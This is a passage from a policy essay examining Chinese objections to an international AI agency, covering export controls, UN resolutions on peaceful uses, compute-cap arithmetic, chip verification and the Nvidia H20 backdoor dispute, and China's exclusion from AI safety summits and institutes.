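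China has a stronger case that a nonproliferation regime would fix its own place in the ranking if the regime puts it in a lower tier than the United States, as the chip controls do, or if the regime also limits countries in the top tier.

Most proposals for an AI agency have no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off. The threshold that OpenAI's founders proposed would apply to projects in any country. The detailed rules could still create a cut-off, for example by approving existing models automatically while making newcomers apply, or by setting safety tests that only companies with years of experience could pass. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to examine such rules closely.

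### The groups that decide what others can buy

A right to peaceful technology is of little use to a country if nobody will sell it that technology. The countries that make sensitive equipment agree among themselves on what to withhold, and each then licenses its own exports. Three of these groups of supplier countries matter here, and China has a different relationship with each.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. For some years in the 1950s, its members withheld more kinds of goods from China than from the Soviet Union. The members dissolved the committee in 1994.

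The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members set guidelines for nuclear exports by consensus, so China, as a member, can block any change.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996. It covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, those with both civil and military uses, including some electronics. Its members include Russia but not China.

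Of these, only COCOM was meant partly to hold China back, and the foreign ministry draws much the same distinction. Its 2024 working paper quotes with approval the existing groups' declared aims that the Nuclear Suppliers Group should not hinder trade unjustly and that the Wassenaar Arrangement is not directed against any state, but it accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of wanting to rebuild COCOM. The ministry also accepts that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use exports, and objects only to what it regards as the misuse of those controls.

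China has used nonproliferation controls too. It voted in 2004 for Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports of materials for weapons of mass destruction, and its 2021 white paper on export controls, which China Daily reproduces, supports that resolution. China has opposed India's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016 on the ground that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India can buy civilian reactors under an exemption from 2008, so it mainly lacks a say in the rules. China's position on India is therefore hard to reconcile with the working paper, which calls taking part in the governance of export controls an "inalienable right of all Member States".

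This record weakens the claim that supplier groups are Western instruments by nature, but it doesn't remove the worry about a new one for AI. China got into the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly because it makes and sells reactors, and a group of countries that make the most advanced chips would have much less reason to invite it. The United States imposed its chip controls without going through any of these groups, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. A standing arrangement among the chip-making countries would make that practice permanent, as the lock-in charge predicts.

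### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

China has taken the complaint to the United Nations in a series of resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology. The General Assembly adopted the first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, on 24 December 2021, five days before the white paper appeared.

The central phrase comes from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for nuclear energy. The resolution extends that right to all states and to peaceful purposes in general. The 2021 text adds that the exchange must comply with relevant international obligations. The same clause in the UN General Assembly's 2024 version omits this qualification, though the 2024 text still warns against abuse of the right for proliferation.

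Extending the phrase in this way changes the bargain. Under the treaty, a non-nuclear country that claims the right to peaceful technology has given up nuclear weapons and let inspectors in. In its working paper, the foreign ministry argues that the right to peaceful use follows from every country's right to development, not from nonproliferation obligations. If that held for AI, a country would be entitled to chips even if it accepted no limits on their use. An IAEA-style agency would then have little to offer in exchange for inspections. Chinese officials may not intend so strict a reading, since they accept some export controls, but their principle conflicts most directly with the usual design of an AI agency on this point.

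Support for the resolutions has grown. In the committee vote of November 2021, the United States was one of 55 countries that voted against the text, as Kristin Huang reported for the *South China Morning Post*. In the full Assembly that December, 78 countries voted for it, 53 voted against, and 32 abstained, according to the UN's voting record. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 94 votes for the 2022 resolution and 105 for the 2024 one, the latter being more than half of the UN's 193 members. Fifteen of the states that voted for the 2024 resolution had not supported the previous one. Liberia and Nauru had voted against it, and Brazil and Colombia were among those that had abstained.

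It is hard to tell how much of this growth reflects agreement with China, because the drafters also softened the wording. Under the 2021 text, control arrangements were to be "open to participation by all States" and place no restrictions on technology that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. By 2024 the arrangements only had to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and avoid "undue" restrictions. SIPRI reads the new language on participation as support for a less radical overhaul of the supplier groups.

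Elsewhere the 2024 text refers more sharply to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and to attempts to impose them "through non-proliferation control arrangements". This is the closest the General Assembly has come to endorsing the containment reading. The Assembly accuses unnamed states of using nonproliferation as a cover, but the arrangements in question concern weapons and dual-use goods, and the text does not mention AI.

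Governments have also understood the resolutions in opposite ways. *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021), from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, justifies a vote in favour by saying that the text is compatible with existing nonproliferation arrangements. New Zealand voted against the 2024 draft because it thought that, despite that year's changes, the text would undermine efforts to stop the spread of weapons and sensitive technologies, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. If Singapore's reason was common, many of the 105 votes are little evidence of whether their governments think the West is containing anyone.

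The resolutions would also do little to free up AI chips. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and one urges states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty creates such obligations for nuclear energy, but no comparable treaty obliges anyone to sell graphics processors. An American official could therefore accept the resolution's wording and keep the export controls.

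Chinese officials have nevertheless linked the resolutions more closely to AI. In an October 2025 statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a Chinese delegate set out principles for military AI, then turned immediately to peaceful use and "undue export control measures". The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Asked about it that day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that AI and other new technologies were developing fast while the gap between North and South widened, and that building a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular. Xinhua, reporting on the press conference (2026), said the resolution passed by a large vote but gave no figures.

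Guo was talking about export controls, as Chinese officials generally do when they discuss these resolutions. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had given a similar answer a month earlier, after the committee vote, according to the business outlet Yicai. The official record thus contains a developed argument that denying technology preserves a hierarchy. Extending that argument to an AI agency requires knowing what the agency would limit.

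### What different limits would do to the gap

Su and Jia expect nuclear-style control to widen the divide between countries and speed up the shift of power towards those that already have the technology. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a team report from Fudan University, warns that developing countries could long remain data providers, consumers and "rule adopters". In Yao's account, the causes include export controls but also scarce computing power and a lack of skills, so many countries would fall behind even without such a regime.

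Both are plausible, but neither gives a way to tell whether a limit would preserve a lead or shrink it. The small calculation below, which uses invented numbers, can do that.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. A follower has 25 units and goes through one and a half doublings a year. The follower starts two doublings behind and gains half a doubling each year, so it catches up after four years, when both have 1,600 units.

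Now suppose that a treaty allows each side one doubling a year. The leader gives up nothing because it was already growing at that pace. The follower loses the extra half doubling a year that would have closed the gap, so the ratio stays at four to one for as long as the treaty lasts. The absolute gap grows from 75 units to 1,200 in four years. This is the core of the lock-in charge, and it holds even if both sides obey the treaty and its drafters mean well.

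A treaty that sets a ceiling has the opposite effect. If neither side may exceed 200 units, the leader reaches the ceiling after one year and stops. The follower needs three doublings to get from 25 to 200, which takes two years at its natural pace. It catches up in half the time it would have needed without a treaty.

That result depends on the follower being able to buy or make the chips. If export controls slow the follower to one doubling every four years, the same three doublings take twelve years.

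| Arrangement (invented figures) | Leader after four years | Follower after four years | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no chip controls | 1,600 | 1,600 | Year 4 |
| One doubling a year for both, no chip controls | 1,600 | 400 | Never |
| Ceiling of 200, no chip controls | 200 | 200 | Year 2 |
| Ceiling of 200, chip controls stay | 200 | 50 | Year 12 |
| No limit, chip controls stay | 1,600 | 50 | Never |

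The bottom two rows fit the lock-in charge least well. Under chip controls, the follower does far better with a ceiling than in an unrestricted race, because the ceiling at least stops the leader. A Chinese government would have reason to welcome a fixed limit if it expected the controls to last and to work, but it would have more to lose from signing if it expected to get around them or to replace American chips with its own.

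Slowing every country equally can also put the follower further behind in time, even if the ratio of compute stays the same. If compute doubles every year, a country with a quarter of the leader's compute has what the leader had two years earlier. If a treaty limited growth to one doubling every two years, the same ratio would put that country four years behind.

The effect of a real agreement would depend on what it limited. Under a limit on compute, a follower could still improve its models by finding more efficient methods, but a limit on capability would rule out that improvement. Under a limit on training runs, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, two countries could train equally large models while one of them had many more chips to run them on. If much of the economic or military value came from running AI at scale, the leader would keep a large part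 of its advantage.

Among actual proposals, the yearly limit that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 is closest to the second row. The 2026 calls for a slowdown that would also keep chip controls in place are even closer to what Chinese analysts fear. An agency that only tested models for safety would not fit any row of the table, since it would not cap either side's compute. Its standards could still slow one side more than the other, but the argument that it would lock in the present ranking would then have to rest on those standards.

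### What benefit-sharing would change

Supporters of an agency can reply that countries would get something in return for accepting the rules. The IAEA shares nuclear techniques as well as carrying out inspections, and the 2024 resolution that China drafted welcomes efforts to strengthen the agency's technical cooperation programme. As Wasil describes them, most proposals for an AI counterpart, and even Chips for Peace, include some sharing of benefits.

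How far this answers the lock-in charge depends on what members would receive. Access to a finished model over the internet could help a hospital or a ministry considerably, but it would do little to teach them how to build one, and the provider could withdraw it. Foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced models lost access for some weeks in 2026. A copy of a model's weights is more secure because nobody can take it back. Only chips, data centres and training in how to use them would let a country move up the ranking by its own efforts.

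Nuclear suppliers have shared the uses of their technology much more freely than its most sensitive processes. They sell reactors and help with medical isotopes, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to show restraint in transferring technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which can also yield material for a bomb. The makers of an AI regime would probably do the same, sharing services but holding back the capacity to train frontier models, since the regime's purpose would be to control that capacity.

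That could be a good deal for a country with no prospect of training such models. But Yao's team wants cooperation to go beyond equipment purchases, platform access and short courses, and to build local computing power, skilled staff and the means to test for safety. A proposal that did so would largely meet the complaint that developing countries must remain rule adopters.

Benefit-sharing would do less for China than for developing countries, because China already has strong models and distributes many of them openly. China lacks the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, the things most American supporters of an agreement are least willing to share. Benefit-sharing therefore answers the charge Chinese officials make on behalf of the developing world better than the one they make for their own country.

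### American opponents who expect China to gain

Some Americans reject AI arms control for the opposite reason. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty would help China at the expense of the United States. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that because China is behind, it would benefit from anything that slowed the United States while China tried to speed up.

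The second ground depends on the type of limit. Under a fixed ceiling, Dodge and Hochberg are right that the follower gains, even if it is honest. Under an equal yearly rate, an honest follower does not gain on the leader, so China would gain only by breaking the rules, which is the first ground again.

Cheating would not always bring the expected advantage. In the invented example, a follower that secretly kept up its one and a half doublings a year would catch the leader in four years, the same as without a treaty, because the treaty lets the leader keep its normal pace. If the treaty halved the permitted rate and only the leader complied, the follower would catch up in two years. The danger to the United States therefore increases the more a treaty slows American companies below their normal pace. The risk of cheating is a serious objection to a sharp slowdown without good inspections,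 but a weak objection to a loose cap.

The argument that China would cheat relies on German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct in trade agreements. These cases show that governments break agreements when they expect no penalty. But the historical record is more mixed than this argument allows. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each side verified the destruction. When Russia later broke that treaty, the American government found out.

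They also cite China's 2025 action plan and its proposal for a world AI organisation as evidence that China strongly prefers AI arms control. The stated aims of both are international cooperation and sharing technology, which is different from asking for a cap on compute. If Chinese leaders believed that a common slowdown would give them the lead, they should have welcomed the calls for one in 2026, but their response was hostile.

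The two camps make contradictory predictions about "AI arms control" partly because they have different agreements in mind. Chinese critics imagine a limit that everyone obeys but that leaves the chip controls in place, while Dodge and Hochberg imagine one that binds only the United States. Each side assumes that the other will escape the burden, and each would be right if the treaty were drafted or enforced badly enough.

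Dodge and Hochberg share the aim that Chinese officials attribute to American policy. They want the United States to deny AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible, through controls on chips, cloud services, software and the movement of skilled people. They think an international regime would hinder this, and call multilateral frameworks for governing AI "a diversion at best". At least some of the Americans who most openly favour containing China therefore oppose the kind of agency that, on the containment reading, is their tool.

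## Why monitoring of chips and data centres is read as surveillance

A cap on computing power is worth signing only if each side can check the other's compliance. Checking would mostly mean monitoring chips and the data centres that house them, which would be much of the daily work of an IAEA-style agency. American export officials want nearly the same information to find out where restricted chips have gone. This overlap is the best reason for the Chinese suspicion that monitoring is surveillance. However, most of the Chinese complaints on record are about functions that American politicians want in American chips, not about an international inspectorate.

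### What inspectors would need to know

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), without arguing for or against an AI agency. The IAEA compares what a government declares with what inspectors find on site and with outside information, including news reports and whatever other governments choose to share. A false declaration goes undetected only if none of these comparisons exposes it. An AI agency would presumably also start from a declaration and check it in the same way.

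In Krawec's version, the operator of each data centre would file a confidential list of its hardware, from AI chips and memory to network equipment and cooling. Together these lists would form a register of advanced chips that shows how large a model each company could train. For example, a site with 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. That is about fifteen times what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A competitor would pay well for that figure, and foreign intelligence services would want it too if the site belonged to an army.

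A register with serial numbers would also reveal smuggling. Anyone with Nvidia's sales records could match each chip to its first buyer and work out who had passed it on. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. China would therefore have to either expose the smugglers' customers and suppliers or make a false declaration and breach the agreement from the start. Negotiators could avoid this with an amnesty for chips already in the country. They could also leave out the serial numbers, but then an operator could move the same chips between sites and have inspectors count them twice.

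Declaring where data centres are gives away less, at least for the big commercial ones, because satellites can see them and their power supply is hard to hide. Krawec proposes a public database of AI activity built from open sources such as company announcements, patents and shipping records for hardware. This would not require China's consent, so China would face this kind of monitoring even if it signed no agreement. But an agreement that covered military sites would require China to tell its rivals where they are, while exempting those sites would let either side put its forbidden training runs there.

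Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips and compare them with the list. They would also see how the operator has wired the chips together, which Chinese engineers have reason to hide because Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by linking hundreds of them into one system. An inspector who could identify the domestic chips in a rack would learn what Chinese factories can now make, and American officials need that information to judge whether the controls on chip-making machines are working. The body that polices the ban on chemical weapons can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notification, as Wasil describes. Such short notice makes it harder for a cheat to move the evidence, but it also makes the secrecy problem worse because honest operators have little time to protect their trade secrets.

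Location checks could replace some of the visits. The common "ping" method uses a server at a known address to send the chip a message, which the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key. The method could hardly distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in Shenzhen, just across the border with the mainland. This matters because the Chinese government has had companies keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong.

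A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it is computing. An international agency could use it to confirm that a declared chip had not moved, while the US Commerce Department could use the same exchange of messages to detect that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in China.

Records of how chips are used reveal much more. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are training, and that developers keep a full record of each large training run. Inspectors would check that every fingerprint on a sample of chips belonged to a declared run. This would let them catch a secret run without watching every chip. But a government that obtained the full records would know when and on what scale a foreign laboratory had trained its models and, to some extent, how. American officials could use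 the records to find Chinese companies training on rented chips abroad, which the rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent.

A chip that reports on itself could also be able to shut down on command. A location check doesn't need that function, but a buyer who can't read the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, can't be sure what the maker has put in it.

### The Nvidia H20 affair

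The Chinese government raised the problem of surveillance with Nvidia in the summer of 2025, over the H20 chip. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for China, and the Trump administration had just allowed the company to resume selling it there.

On 15 May 2025, US Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to be able to tell where the chips were. Bill Foster, a Democratic supporter of the bill, also wanted to stop chips without an export licence from starting up. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", or hidden means of outside access.

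Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the official statement. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" was already mature. It told the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents, but did not report any test of an H20.

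The main threat to Nvidia after its summons was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. A summons is not itself a penalty in Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. The next day a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" asked for "convincing security proofs" (Reuters, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). News outlets around the world attributed the commentary to *People's Daily*, which would have made it a serious signal from the leadership. David Bandurski of the China Media Project showed that it never ran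 in the newspaper. Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor, had written it for one of the paper's WeChat accounts, recorded an accompanying video, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Bandurski calls this an attack-dog tactic. The post is good evidence that the authorities wanted to pressure Nvidia, but not that the leadership had concluded the chip was compromised.

On 5 August NVIDIA published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at American politicians at least as much as at Chinese regulators. It argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. As a warning, it cited the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to listen in. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. NVIDIA did not object to monitoring software that the customer controls and has agreed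 to.

Global Times instead cited the Clipper chip in its Chinese edition that month as evidence that American agencies had planted backdoors before. The article, by Ma Jun and Wu Yan, is the most detailed Chinese account of how a backdoor might work. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told them that a driver update could carry code that works out a chip's location from nearby wireless networks, and that American intelligence might plant the code without the manufacturer's knowledge. Analysts at another security company, Qi An Xin, suggested that a backdoor could be a circuit that cuts the chip's power on a remote command, or a start-up program that checks location or licence and won't run if the check fails.

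State media were less careful. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that Nvidia chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Sun's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. It also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and reminded consumers they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. These are odd additions to a warning about sabotage, and they suggest the writer was at least partly trying to help Chinese chipmakers.

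Engineers can build tracking and shutdown functions into a chip, and American politicians wanted tracking, with at least one wanting a form of shutdown. But nobody showed the third claim in the Chinese case, that the H20 had either function. Nvidia's denial does not settle the matter. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, pointed out in the same Global Times article that outsiders could not quickly check the company's word, because most details of the chip's design are secret and its firmware is closed. This is a fair point, and it applies to any closed chip from any country. Chinese analysts also noticed that the United States had worked against Huawei on security grounds while exporting hardware that could itself be used to spy, according to ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips*. Like the American case against Huawei, the case against Nvidia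 rests largely on what a government could force the company to do.

The government then steered companies away from some Nvidia chips, either acting on its suspicion or using it as a pretext. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. But in January 2026 the government let three of the largest companies buy the H200, according to a Washington Examiner caption citing Reuters. In August it allowed small batches into the mainland.

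China's decision to allow a stronger Nvidia chip is hard to reconcile with a belief that Nvidia's products contain an American off switch. The decision fits better with a government that wanted to protect Huawei's sales but still needed some foreign chips. The warning about government and security work looks like ordinary caution, though, and officials may well have had both motives.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

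The bill has changed considerably since it alarmed the Chinese regulator. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, Tom Cotton's original Senate version gave exporters 180 days to fit their chips with location checks and required them to report any chip that someone had diverted or tampered with. Two months later, a revised House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let exporters choose between periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, pings from a trusted server, or another method that the Commerce Secretary approved. Audits and certificates require no new function in the chip. None of the three named methods switches a chip off, though a suspicious reader could see room for one that does in the open category.

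The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. In this respect the bill is weaker than the nuclear inspections that people compare it with.

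American chipmakers have also resisted mandatory chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator was correct that the technology was feasible, but that does not show that the H20 contained it.

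At the start of December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. The text of the defence package had not yet appeared.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer businesses that rent out AI computing, to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software verifies the identity and location of chips to help customers comply with US export rules, and it already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It estimates location from data that the servers send and from the delay in their signals (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas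 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

In August 2025 Nvidia had defended monitoring software as optional and under the customer's control. For these customers it will no longer be optional, and US government auditors can use the results. Chinese critics who expected American chips to report their location for the benefit of American officials can fairly say that this has begun to happen. However, the software is not secret or part of the hardware, and Nvidia describes it as a way to identify and locate chips, without mentioning disabling them. The requirement to run it also came sixteen months after the summons, so it proves nothing about the H20.

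The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, answers the charge of surveillance by arguing that pings protect privacy and that the Commerce Department could approve more exports if it knew where chips ended up. The prospect of more exports may persuade Malaysia, which would get the additional chips, but it offers little to China, since the checks are meant to ensure that chips have not gone there.

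### Objections to the inspectorate itself

In the H20 affair, the internet regulator was dealing with a company's product. Jessica Durdu's opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), appeared two weeks later and was about an American bill. Nobody in the affair was talking about an international agency. A person could agree with both the regulator and Durdu and still want inspectors from an international body to count chips in China and the United States alike.

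Su and Jia, the Shanghai scholars who reject the nuclear model, doubt that AI inspectors would know what to look for, but this objection is unrelated to spying. Li Yuhua's warning about compute monitoring, part of the Chinese response to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, relates more closely to surveillance.

Chinese diplomats have objected to other international inspection regimes on the grounds that they could be used for spying. In the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, China opposed letting one country's intelligence trigger an inspection of another. It also wanted any inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's executive council. It eventually accepted a threshold of 30 votes out of 51 and signed in 1996, but it has not ratified the treaty. If that is a guide, Chinese negotiators would fight over who can order a data centre inspection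 and on what evidence, but might then agree to inspections.

At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called for work on ways to verify AI safety commitments while protecting privacy. They were speaking for themselves, but they evidently thought research could reduce the secrecy problem.

### How far neutral verification would help

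Designs for neutral verification are meant to allow checks without enabling spying. They address different Chinese concerns, and none addresses all of them.

An obvious first step is to give the monitoring to an international body. China would then help choose the staff and write the procedures, and the raw data would not go straight to the US Commerce Department. Krawec's hardware lists would be confidential, as declarations to the IAEA are. But confidentiality depends on the people who hold the data. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A neutral body would also still receive tips from governments, and the United States can supply far more of them than most.

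It would be safer if the inspectors never saw the secret. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads that measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed the inspector only whether it passed agreed tests. They never put the system into regular use, but the idea could also apply to AI. A sealed computer could compare a developer's training records with the fingerprints from its chips and report only that they matched, or that no training run had exceeded the limit. That would protect trade secrets and much of what a military wants to hide.

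Each side would still have to trust that the sealed computer did what its builders said and leaked nothing, which is the same problem as with the H20 chip. To build that trust, the two governments could make the device together, or each could pick one at random from a batch and take it apart. Taking a device apart works well for a simple instrument but much less well for a modern AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, so a good design would keep the trusted part as small and simple as possible.

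Equal inspection of American sites would address a different complaint, that China would have to follow rules the United States escapes. The nuclear precedent is poor, since the five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspectors only at sites they have chosen to offer. An AI agreement that sent inspectors into American and Chinese data centres on the same terms would be much fairer. It would also give Chinese officials a reason to make the inspections work, because they would learn something about American laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg, and Americans who think like them, would presumably object for that reason.

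Running the regime on Chinese-made chips would be the most direct way to address the fear of an American backdoor, but American inspectors would have no more reason to trust a log from a Huawei chip than Chinese engineers have to trust one from Nvidia. Both sides could instead rely on equipment outside the chip, such as meters on the power supply and network cables, which show roughly how much computing a data centre is doing without any help from the manufacturer. The register would still have to include the Chinese chips, so American officials would learn how many China can make. China may consider that figure more sensitive than anything about its imported chips.

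Even equal inspection would have unequal consequences, because only China is under chip controls. A count of Chinese hardware would help the United States enforce those controls, but China would gain no comparable power from a count of American hardware. The agreement could forbid the United States from using the count this way, but China could hardly check that American officials had complied. A more reliable solution would be to lift the controls on chips that go to declared and inspected data centres. Chinese companies would then have a reason to register their chips, because they could buy more. In December 2026 Congress was moving in the opposite direction. Another measure bound for the defence bill would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The terms Faisal reports include no exception for buyers that admit inspectors.

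## The charge of exclusive clubs and the slogan of true multilateralism

Chinese officials also object to who writes the rules for AI, regardless of what the rules would limit or how inspectors would check compliance. They say a few rich countries settle the rules among themselves and then expect everyone else to obey. They call such arrangements "exclusive groups" or "small circles" and recommend "true multilateralism" instead, in which all states make the rules, mainly through the United Nations.

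A closed group can deny outsiders a say in the rules or access to chips and models. Chinese statements seldom distinguish between these two kinds of exclusion, but an IAEA-style agency would mostly write rules and check compliance. The AI summits and the network of safety institutes are therefore a better guide than the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica to how China might be treated in such an agency.

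### The AI summits from Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China despite objections from members of the governing party, including former prime minister Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm but is not binding.

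The hosts left China out of a meeting on the summit's second day, at which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing new models. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes part of the summit as aimed at "like-minded countries", meaning democracies.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, used the same invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The summit's two main political texts were a leaders' declaration, which ten countries and the European Union signed on 21 May, and a ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed the next day (Australian Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

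The common claim that China declined to sign "the Seoul text" can only be true of the ministers' statement, since China was not invited to the leaders' session. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of their agreement. The list of countries in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) confirms that China did not join. The Canadian foundation's claim that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial text appears to be wrong.

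The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly explained its decision. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, writes that the government thought the agreed framework excluded the views of China and developing countries. This is plausible for China, given the leaders' session, but less convincing for developing countries, because India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed. The ministers also went beyond the Bletchley text by agreeing to work on thresholds for "severe risk" and guidelines for testing, and the Chinese government may simply not have wanted to take on that work under those terms.

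A second Seoul summit, in September 2024, adds to the confusion. It dealt with military AI, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that China declined to endorse its "blueprint" after endorsing a milder text in The Hague the year before. At the third summit in that series, held in Spain, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

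The AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025 is the clearest exception to the pattern Chinese officials describe. Kong notes that China and 60 other countries signed its declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The outcome suited China better than it suited those two governments, which had done the most to start the summit series.

### The network of safety institutes

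China's absence from the cooperation on testing is easier to document. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, on the basis of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the ten countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also refers to the session on testing at Bletchley.

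The plan was to link the countries' AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. According to the Korea Economic Institute, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the network would first meet in San Francisco later that year. The meeting took place in November 2024, and China was not a member of the network.

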